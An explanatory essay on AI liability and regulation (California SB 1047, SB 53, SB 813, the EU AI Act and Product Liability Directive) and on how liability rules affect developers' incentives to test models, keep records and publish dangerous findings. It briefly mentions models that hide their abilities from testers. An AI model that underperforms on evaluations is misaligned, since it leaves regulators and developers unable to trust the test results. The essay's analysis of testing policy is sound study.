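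Later versions of the bill, which replaced the original certifiers with "independent verification organizations", dropped the presumption altogether, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that McNerney had made that replacement by 5 January 2026.

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. SB 1047's factors had almost the same wording. A developer cannot be liable solely for failing to meet one of the standards, and the law does not require developers to hire an auditor.

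The final law contains no liability shield. It gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for identifying competent auditors. A developer may pay its auditor at market rates but cannot make the payment depend on the result. The law defines an audit as a check of the internal controls needed to comply with state law, so these audits have the same limitation as the Illinois audit. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

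### The EU AI Act and models similar to safe ones

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to test them. A model is presumed to fall into this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since August 2026.

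A company that ran outdated tests can therefore be in breach even if its model is harmless. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a careless developer kept its exemption as long as its conclusion was right. A company that ran excellent tests but missed a danger has a good defence in Europe, because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. The Commission can also run its own evaluation of a model.

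The Act has a provision loosely similar to the limited duty exemption. A provider whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept that argument, whereas in California the developer would have decided and the state could have objected afterwards.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Its safety chapter requires testers to at least match the effort of people who might misuse the model, and to guard against models that hide their abilities. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice, so following industry custom would be a weak defence. Even if most developers were still testing models' hacking abilities with small computing budgets in 2027, the code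 would require developers to consider AISI's findings that larger budgets reveal more.

The code also lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer can, for example, skip evaluation by independent outsiders. The idea resembles SB 1047's comparison before training, but the conditions are stricter:

- The reference model has generally been through the full risk assessment, and the Commission's AI Office has received the report on it.
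- The developer knows enough about the reference model, including its design and safeguards. The code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- No known difference between the two models could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

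These conditions avoid much of the trouble that a chain of exemptions could have caused in California. In the earlier example, testers examined only model A, and the developers of B and C relied on comparisons. Under the code, B's developer would rarely know enough about a competitor's model A to use it for comparison. C's developer generally couldn't use B, because B had not undergone the full assessment. The last two conditions also exclude a model that is mediocre at most things but unusually good at breaking into networks, if its developer knows it trained the model for this.

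Unlike section 22603 of SB 1047, the code also covers what happens when the reference model turns out to be unsafe. The developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work it skipped. This process is orderly, but six months is a long time to keep selling a model that has lost its main evidence of safety.

Signing the code and following it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act. Like the American audits, it is not conclusive.

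The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Fines don't compensate people who are harmed, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive provides for compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and settles for Europe that software, including AI systems, is a product, which American courts are still debating. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

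Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Testing would not be a defence, however long it lasted. A criminal's part in causing the damage doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the product also caused it.

A developer can still avoid liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence resembles the one the California Supreme Court allowed in *Anderson*, but it applies to claims about design as well as warnings. EU countries can exclude it in some circumstances.

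The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in an older directive in 1997, in a case between the Commission and the United Kingdom. It held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what its industry usually did. But that knowledge had to be accessible when the manufacturer put the product into circulation. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave the example of a discovery published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer might not reasonably have been able to access.

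If courts read the new directive in the same way, a rival's finding would count once it was accessible, even if it contradicted the rest of the field, but a memo kept in the rival's files would not. This is close to the more lenient reading of the identified-risk clause, except that a university's discovery would count as much as another developer's.

The new directive also covers knowledge that emerges after release, while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance because it can issue updates. The identified-risk clause covered only what was known at release. In the power supplier's case, a report published on 16 March would have come two weeks too late to count under the clause. Under the directive, the company could hardly claim that the defect was still undiscoverable in October if it had been running the model on its own servers and could have changed it since March.

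The supplier itself could not claim under the directive, however, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. It would have to use national negligence law. A person injured in the blackout could sue under the directive, as could a household whose equipment the attack had destroyed, but they would still have to show that the model was defective and not merely powerful. The AI Act might help them, because a court presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

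### The laws side by side

The table includes the final text of SB 1047 for comparison, although it never became law. "Who can sue" refers to claims under each law itself.

| Law | Duty to test | Standard of care | Effect of passing a test or audit | Whose knowledge counts | Who can sue | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Yes, before use or release | Reasonable care | Relevant, not conclusive | A careful developer's, compared with similar developers | Attorney General | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
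| California SB 53 | As promised in the developer's framework | Follow the framework; make honest and reasonable statements | None specified | What a reasonable developer would have known when making the statement | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As promised in the framework | As in SB 53 | None specified | As in SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
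| Illinois SB 315 | As promised in the framework, with yearly audits from 2028 | Follow the framework | Evidence that the developer followed its framework | Mainly what the framework takes into account | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | None | Left to existing law | Relevant, not conclusive | Left to existing law | Nobody under SB 813; victims under existing law | None |
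| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluation | Following the code helps, but is not conclusive | Experts at the forefront of the field | No private claim for damages; the Commission imposes fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None | Strict liability for defects | No defence in itself | Anyone's, if accessible | Injured individuals | No cap on damages |

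None of these laws makes a developer responsible for a single competitor's unpublished finding. The three American framework laws instead require developers to explain how they take account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The rival's discovery about hacking tools was public in January 2026, but the industry might have needed another year to reach a consensus on it.

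### Federal bills and pre-emption

Two bills that senators introduced in 2025 would move American law in opposite directions. Neither has become law, and both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act, proposed by the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. Victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers in federal court on claims including defective design and failure to warn. A design claim would depend largely on whether the developer took reasonable care over foreseeable risks, so the developer's tests would be important evidence but would not guarantee a successful defense. The power supplier would benefit mainly because it would no longer have to argue about whether a model is a product.

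The RISE Act, a bill from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would give developers immunity for errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish documents describing the model, its tests and its known limits, and update them within 30 days of discovering a serious new kind of failure. The immunity would depend on this disclosure, not on the test results, and would not cover recklessness. The company in the power supplier's case could not have claimed it, because the people who used its product were criminals rather than professionals serving clients.

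A federal law could also displace, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois and California have both passed new AI laws since. When Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

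The state laws leave room for federal rules. California and New York can accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents, and Illinois can also accept federal equivalents for risk mitigation and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers.

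The wording of a federal pre-emption law would matter more to the power supplier than whether SB 53 survives. If the law displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, the AI developer would escape a penalty of at most $1 million. If it also displaced negligence and product liability claims, the supplier could lose its $600 million claim.

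## What such a rule does to testing, record-keeping and publication

A liability rule affects a developer's decisions long before anyone sues, including whether to run another test, how much to write down and whether to tell anyone, because some of these choices carry less legal risk than others. A rule that imposes liability for known dangers could encourage developers to look for them, but it could also encourage them to avoid finding out.

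### When a test pays for itself

Suppose a developer has finished a model and is considering one more capability test, which costs $2 million. There is a 5 percent chance that the model has a hazardous capability, which will cause $400 million of harm without safeguards. Safeguards that remove the danger cost $50 million.

A developer that runs the test always pays $2 million, and one time in twenty it also pays $50 million for safeguards, so testing costs $4.5 million on average. If it skips the test and releases the model without safeguards, the expected harm is 5 percent of $400 million, or $20 million. Installing the safeguards without testing would cost $50 million. Testing is therefore the best choice for society, but the developer's choice depends on who pays for the harm.

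| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it tests | Expected cost if it does not | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only for dangers it knew about | $4.5 million | $0 | No test |
| Strict liability | $4.5 million | $20 million | Test |
| Liable if others had identified the danger | $4.5 million | $20 million × chance that others had found it | Test if that chance exceeds 22.5% |

Under the identified-risk rule, the threshold is 4.5 divided by 20, or 22.5 percent. It is reached if a single comparable rival has a 22.5 percent chance of finding the danger before the release, or if four such rivals working independently each have about a 6 percent chance.

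These figures assume that the test is always right, the safeguards always work, victims can prove their case, the developer can pay them, and a developer that skips the test doesn't read about other people's tests. They also leave out reputation and lost sales.

The decision to test depends more on the developer's wealth than on the test's accuracy. If the test catches the danger only 70 percent of the time, the developer's expected cost under strict liability is still $9.75 million with the test, compared with $20 million without it. Under the identified-risk rule, the threshold rises only to about 27 percent. But a developer with less than $90 million to lose would skip the test even under strict liability, because its expected liability, 5 percent of its assets, would be less than the $4.5 million expected cost of testing.

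SB 1047 required developers without an exemption to test their finished models, so whether to test was not entirely their choice. The clause's incentive would have mattered most to developers that claimed the exemption before training and to those deciding how thoroughly to test.

### Why the details of a negligence rule matter

The economic theory behind this example goes back to *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992). *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarizes Shavell's finding that strict liability leads people to learn as much about the risks they create as society would want. Negligence does this only under some versions of the rule. The versions differ in whether a court considers only how careful the defendant was or also whether it informed itself.

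Whether the hypothetical developer is liable may depend on whether the court considers the missing safeguards or the missing test. If the court considers only the safeguards, the developer can say it knew only of a 5 percent chance of danger. The safeguards would have cost $50 million and prevented $20 million of expected harm, so under Judge Hand's formula the developer was not careless to omit them. If the court considers the missing test, the developer loses, because the test would have cost $2 million and saved an average of $17.5 million after paying for any safeguards.

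A negligence rule can also encourage too much testing, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another paper that Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise. A developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the harm that remains. Suppose the $50 million safeguards are the best available but still leave $100 million of harm. A test then saves society $12.5 million, before subtracting its cost. It saves the developer $17.5 million, because the victims bear the remaining harm, so the developer would pay up to $5 million more for the test than it is worth to society. Private incentives to test can therefore be stronger or weaker than social ones, though few people would list excessive testing among the AI industry's problems.

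Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make people prefer not to know about a risk, even when the information is free. Suppose the test cost nothing but the safeguards cost $380 million. Testing would reduce the average cost from $20 million to $19 million. But an untested developer could buy full insurance for a fixed $20 million, while a tested one would face a 5 percent chance of having to pay $380 million for safeguards. A cautious company might reasonably skip the test and buy the insurance.

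Insurance weakens the incentive to test only if the insurer asks few questions. Weil expects compulsory insurance to have the opposite effect, because a reckless developer would first have to convince a more cautious insurer to cover it. An insurer that demanded good tests before setting a price would restore much of that incentive. But it would need people who can judge those tests, and it would face the same uncertainty about false negatives as everyone else.

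### Reading other people's findings instead of testing

The 22.5 percent threshold applies when a developer cannot find out what others know. If the law counts only published findings, the developer can read them, which is cheaper than testing.

Suppose a thorough search costs $50,000 and there is a 50 percent chance that somebody has published the danger, if it exists. The developer searches and pays for safeguards only if it finds a warning. Its expected cost is $50,000 for the search plus a 2.5 percent chance of paying $50 million for safeguards, or $1.3 million in total, which is much less than the $4.5 million it would spend on testing. It also avoids all liability, because the rule doesn't cover dangers that nobody has published. But half of the dangerous models are still released without safeguards, and the expected harm is $10 million.

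The two readings of the clause give developers different incentives. If only published findings count, developers have a reason to keep up with the field, and a developer that does so can safely leave the discovering to others. Under the literal reading, secret findings also count, and since no search will reveal those, a developer can protect itself only by testing. The literal reading is less fair, but it gives developers a stronger reason to look for themselves. The difference is smaller if the published finding describes a better test instead of a danger in a particular model, because the developer then has to run that test, and keeping up with the field spares it less testing.

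The literal reading is also weak because each developer's reason to test depends on whether the others do. If every comparable developer tests, each has good reason to do so, since it can expect somebody to find the danger. But when nobody tests, nobody identifies anything, and each developer can safely do nothing. Either situation could persist without any agreement between the companies. The official bodies on the list were useful because a single finding by NIST or the Frontier Model Division could end the inaction in the second case.

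### Whether companies test less when they have to publish

Customers also affect what a company wants to know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. It compares a law that makes them disclose what they learn with one that lets them keep quiet.

Suppose a company earns $62 million if it shows customers a good test result and $20 million if it shows a bad one, and each result is equally likely. If customers know it has not tested, it earns $40 million. Under mandatory disclosure, the company earns $41 million on average if it tests, which is $1 million more than if it doesn't, so a $2 million test is not worth running.

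Under voluntary disclosure, the company can hide a bad result. Customers know this, so they trust silent companies a little less, but they don't assume the worst, since many companies are silent only because they never tested. Each silent company earns $38 million. A company that tests earns $62 million if the result is good and $38 million if it hides a bad one. The average is $50 million, compared with $38 million for not testing, so the company runs the test.

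Customers therefore hear more good news when companies may hide bad news. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers, and that the same is true under negligence. Under strict liability, the choice between the rules makes no difference, because customers know they will receive compensation and so need not worry about the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell's model only partly fits AI. It assumes that the product harms its buyers. In the power supplier's case, the victim was a stranger, and the company's customers would have had little reason to pay less for an AI model that endangered somebody else. It also assumes that each company makes a different product, so that one company's disclosure has no effect on another. Polinsky and Shavell assume this to keep the analysis simple, but the purpose of the identified-risk clause is to make one company's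 disclosure affect others.

Polinsky and Shavell agree that requiring the tests as well as the disclosure would solve this if regulators knew exactly what to require, but their examples show how hard that is. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but don't require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers have to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous. A law that listed AI tests would have similar gaps, and new ones would probably appear faster.

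### Who gains from publishing a dangerous finding

Suppose four developers have comparable, untested models, each with the 5 percent chance of danger from the first example. A fifth developer publishes a method for finding that danger. If the law counts published findings, each rival has to test or face $20 million in expected liability. The four spend a combined $18 million on average, including safeguards, and prevent $80 million of expected harm. The developer that published the method gains nothing from this except any advantage from its rivals' delays.

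A developer that publishes its safety findings takes a legal risk. The risk is fairly small if it found the danger before release and installed safeguards, since the finding shows that it was careful. The risk is much greater if the model was already on sale. The developer's knowledge of the danger makes it responsible whether or not it publishes, but publishing gives every future plaintiff proof of that knowledge. Developers therefore have the most reason to withhold findings about models already in use, which are the findings other developers most need.

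Under the literal reading, a developer could even hurt a competitor by keeping a finding secret and fixing only its own model. Few companies would probably do this when a catastrophe is possible, but the law shouldn't reward those that do.

Sharing findings confidentially, for instance through the Frontier Model Forum, avoids some of these problems because it warns other developers without informing the public or attackers. But it also creates a dated record that the recipients knew about a finding, so their lawyers might prefer that nobody open the message. A legislature could reduce that concern by giving recipients a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to investigate a shared finding before it counts against them. Without a time limit, companies could use the exchange to keep findings from ever counting against them.

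A developer may also fail to keep its findings secret, because each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's documents before trial through discovery. Each side can usually seek documents from outsiders too, with protection for trade secrets. But a finding that the state can't prove doesn't affect a developer's calculation. If the Attorney General could prove only half of all secret findings, the chance that others had found the danger would have to exceed 45 percent, rather than 22.5 percent, for testing to be worthwhile.

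SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have helped expose some violations. Under the California Legislature's April text, a developer could not stop an employee from reporting to the Attorney General, or punish one for doing so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking section 22603. The protection extended to contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers. Developers also had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the person who complained, and show the complaints at least quarterly to directors who had no conflict of interest.

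These rules were aimed at a company's own violations. An employee of the power supplier who knew that managers had discarded a bad test result would clearly have been able to report it to the state. But a tester at the rival would have had no violation to report, because the rival had found the same weakness and dealt with it properly. The rules therefore did little to reveal what other developers knew, and the identified-risk clause depended on that knowledge.

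### Evidence from chemicals and medical products

The best-known argument that liability discourages testing concerns the chemical industry. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States.

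Wagner blames this partly on the rules of proof. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to produce scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer did no research, there may be none to produce, and the case fails. If the manufacturer did some and found a danger, its findings give the victim the missing evidence. Wagner calls these effects "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did state-of-the-art research, but plaintiffs often choose the court, and a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short of that standard.

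She objects to Shavell for the same reason, arguing that his result for strict liability assumes that victims can get the evidence elsewhere. The invented example supports her argument. If victims had only a 20 percent chance of proving that the model caused the harm, the untested developer's expected liability would fall from $20 million to $4 million, and it would skip the test.

The missing research is consistent with Wagner's theory but does not prove it. Manufacturers may also have skipped tests because testing was expensive and regulators rarely required it. By 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency had required tests for only 4 percent of new chemicals, according to a book that Wagner cites. We also can't observe how much the same manufacturers would have tested without liability. Wagner wrote in 1997 that nobody appeared to have systematically studied how liability rules affect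 testing for delayed harms. The figures therefore show that liability did not produce enough testing on its own, but not that it reduced testing.

Drug and medical device cases suggest that neglecting safety research does not always protect a company either. Merrell did little safety research on its morning-sickness drug Bendectin, all of it after the drug was on the market. The evidence that Bendectin caused birth defects was weak, but a Texas jury awarded one family $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to $15 million. A researcher who surveyed several of the jurors found that they had spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. In the breast implant cases, where manufacturers had also neglected testing, two thirds of the verdicts for plaintiffs included punitive damages.

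Wagner suspects that juries in such cases apply the rules on causation loosely to punish companies that chose not to know. If so, neither ignorance nor testing reliably protects a manufacturer from liability. Because awards would depend on how angry a jury is years later, they give a manufacturer little guidance when it sets its research budget.

Wagner limits her argument about chemical manufacturers largely to delayed harms that are hard to trace, and some harms from AI are different. A blackout, for example, happens at once, and experts can later run the test that the developer left out. A biological attack might be much harder to trace to a model's advice. The California Legislature's April text required developers to make harm traceable, as far as reasonably possible, to the model and the user responsible. That duty did not apply to exempt models, for which such evidence might have mattered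 just as much.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Wagner proposes to reverse both incentives. If a manufacturer has not done a minimum amount of testing, the court would presume that its product caused the victim's harm, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. If it has done comprehensive tests and found the product safe, nobody could sue the manufacturer. Manufacturers would get five to ten years to prepare, and ideally a panel of scientists would set the minimum.

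The presumption would work well for AI. In the power supplier's case, the company, which understands its model better than anyone, would have to show that the model made no difference. The immunity is harder to defend, because even a comprehensive set of capability tests can miss a capability. A developer with complete immunity would also lose interest in any danger the official tests did not cover. A better reward might be protection from punitive damages, or a rebuttable presumption of care like the one once proposed in SB 813.

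Courts have sometimes made similar adjustments themselves. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although an inspector had told the hotel three times that it was breaking the safety rules. Nobody could show how they had drowned, but the California Supreme Court ruled for the family. A developer that broke a legal duty to test might face the same reasoning. But the duty would have to come from the law itself, and SB 53 requires only the tests a developer has promised.

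Other proposals aim more directly at producing the missing knowledge. *The Knowledge Remedy* (Lahav, 2020) considers what judges can do when nobody has produced the studies that a case requires, often because it was in the defendant's interest not to. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) builds on that work and argues that liability should make companies rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know. For AI, a court could order a developer to preserve a model and pay independent experts to run the missing test, which would be much quicker than a years-long study of a chemical.

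None of this guarantees that a company will accept bad news. Wagner (2004) warns that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money discrediting public research that suggests they cause harm. The identified-risk clause could have encouraged this, because a developer that wanted to keep its exemption would have had a reason to attack a rival's finding or argue that NIST's tests did not apply to its model. Some of those criticisms would have been correct, so the law could hardly have discouraged all of them.

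### How developers treat inconclusive tests

Test results are often inconclusive. Suppose 40 percent of models with the hazardous capability get a borderline score, compared with 5 percent of those without it. If the chance of danger was 5 percent before the test, a borderline score raises it to about 30 percent. The expected harm is then roughly $119 million, so a developer that had to pay for that harm would install the $50 million safeguards, even though the model is probably harmless. In this example, the developer would install them whenever the chance of danger exceeded 12.5 percent.

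Leading developers now follow a similar logic in some of their decisions. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Its system card treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that requires stronger safeguards under OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* took the same precaution for hacking.

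In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached "Critical", the highest level, in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*. It had therefore tightened its controls while still uncertain whether the model had reached that level.

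This resembles the burden of proof in SB 1047, under which a developer that could not reasonably rule out a hazardous capability kept all its duties. But OpenAI's levels differ from the bill's definition, so a "High" model might still have qualified for the exemption.

Whether a model passes a safety test depends heavily on where the company sets its threshold. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both can be true, because a model may help experts work faster without enabling new kinds of weapons. But a victim's lawyer would quote the first finding, and a court would not have to adopt Anthropic's threshold.

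Under the identified-risk clause, that statement might also have counted against other developers. Anthropic had tested its own model and described a danger in it, so a developer of a comparable model would have had trouble calling the same danger unforeseeable. "We cannot rule it out" is less definite because it means that the evidence is insufficient. A court might not treat it as identifying a danger unless the developer also explained what had raised its concern.

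Voluntary policy explains these cautious designations more directly than liability does, although negligence law does give developers a reason to record that they took a risk seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published policies that link test results to safeguards, and OpenAI made its first decision of this kind months before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since then, large developers have also had a legal duty to follow their published frameworks, so the later decisions may reflect both policy and law.

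The designations also fit poorly with the theory that developers choose to stay ignorant. If developers mainly feared creating evidence, they would be unlikely to publish reports saying that their models might be dangerous. Perhaps they want to keep public promises or avoid harsher regulation, and customers also take a reputation for dangerous hacking ability as a sign that a model is powerful. But we see only the results that companies publish, so this is weak evidence about tests they never ran.

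### What a good record would contain

A developer that wants to defend its conclusion later needs to show what it knew at the time and what it did about it, which a final report that the model passed cannot do alone. Missing records can seriously weaken its defence. In *Elam v. Alcolac*, a Missouri case that Wagner discusses, a chemical plant had repeatedly released toxic substances without recording them. The neighbours could not prove exactly what they had breathed in, but the court would not let the company benefit from its own failure to keep records.

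The developer should start the record with a dated search for other people's findings and repeat the search shortly before release. These entries are invented examples of what a better-run company might have recorded by 27 February 2026 in the power supplier's case.

| Finding by others | Published | Company's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools make a rival's model much better at break-ins | 15 January | Repeats its practice break-ins with the tools | Most now succeed, so it postpones the release |
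| A common scoring program records some successes as failures | 9 February | Runs a known attack to check its own scores | Finds no error |
| Extra training raises a smaller model's scores on toxin questions | 20 February | Has not repeated it, for lack of suitable data | Leaves the question open and claims no exemption |

The third entry is uncomfortable, but it makes the others more believable, because nobody would believe a log in which every warning turned out to be irrelevant. If the company decides that a finding doesn't apply, it should record its reasons, who made the decision, and the objections of any tester who disagreed. The reasons should be specific enough for a court to check, such as "our model loses track of its plan" rather than "not relevant".

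The company also needs to record its elicitation in enough detail to show where the testers stopped, and a list of techniques is not enough. For the practice break-ins, the record needs to include the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget for each attempt, any further training and whether the success rate was still rising at the end.

The company should set and record its safety margin before testing begins. If it considers a model dangerous once the model can take control of sixteen of twenty practice machines, it might require safeguards at ten. The margin should reflect what the tests could miss, so a company that tests with a small budget or few attempts needs a larger one. The company should also record its reasons for any later change to the threshold, because a court will be suspicious if it raises the limit from ten to fourteen the day after the model scores twelve.

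All of this would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the tests. The California Legislature's April text required enough detail for third parties to do so, but a developer should also let someone do it. The outsiders need the same version of the model and the freedom to add their own tests, and their fee should not depend on the result. The developer should also keep that version afterwards, in case a court needs the results of a test the developer left out.

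Finally, the record should list the events that require the company to reconsider its decision, such as a new version of the model, a new kind of tool, a serious incident or a relevant finding by another developer. It should also set a deadline for doing so and name someone with the authority to restrict access in the meantime. When AISI and Irregular reported in March 2026 that tests with small computing budgets miss hacking ability, a company with such a rule would have had to rerun its February tests, even though its model was already on sale. A company that lets anyone download its model cannot take it back, so it needs a wider safety margin before release.
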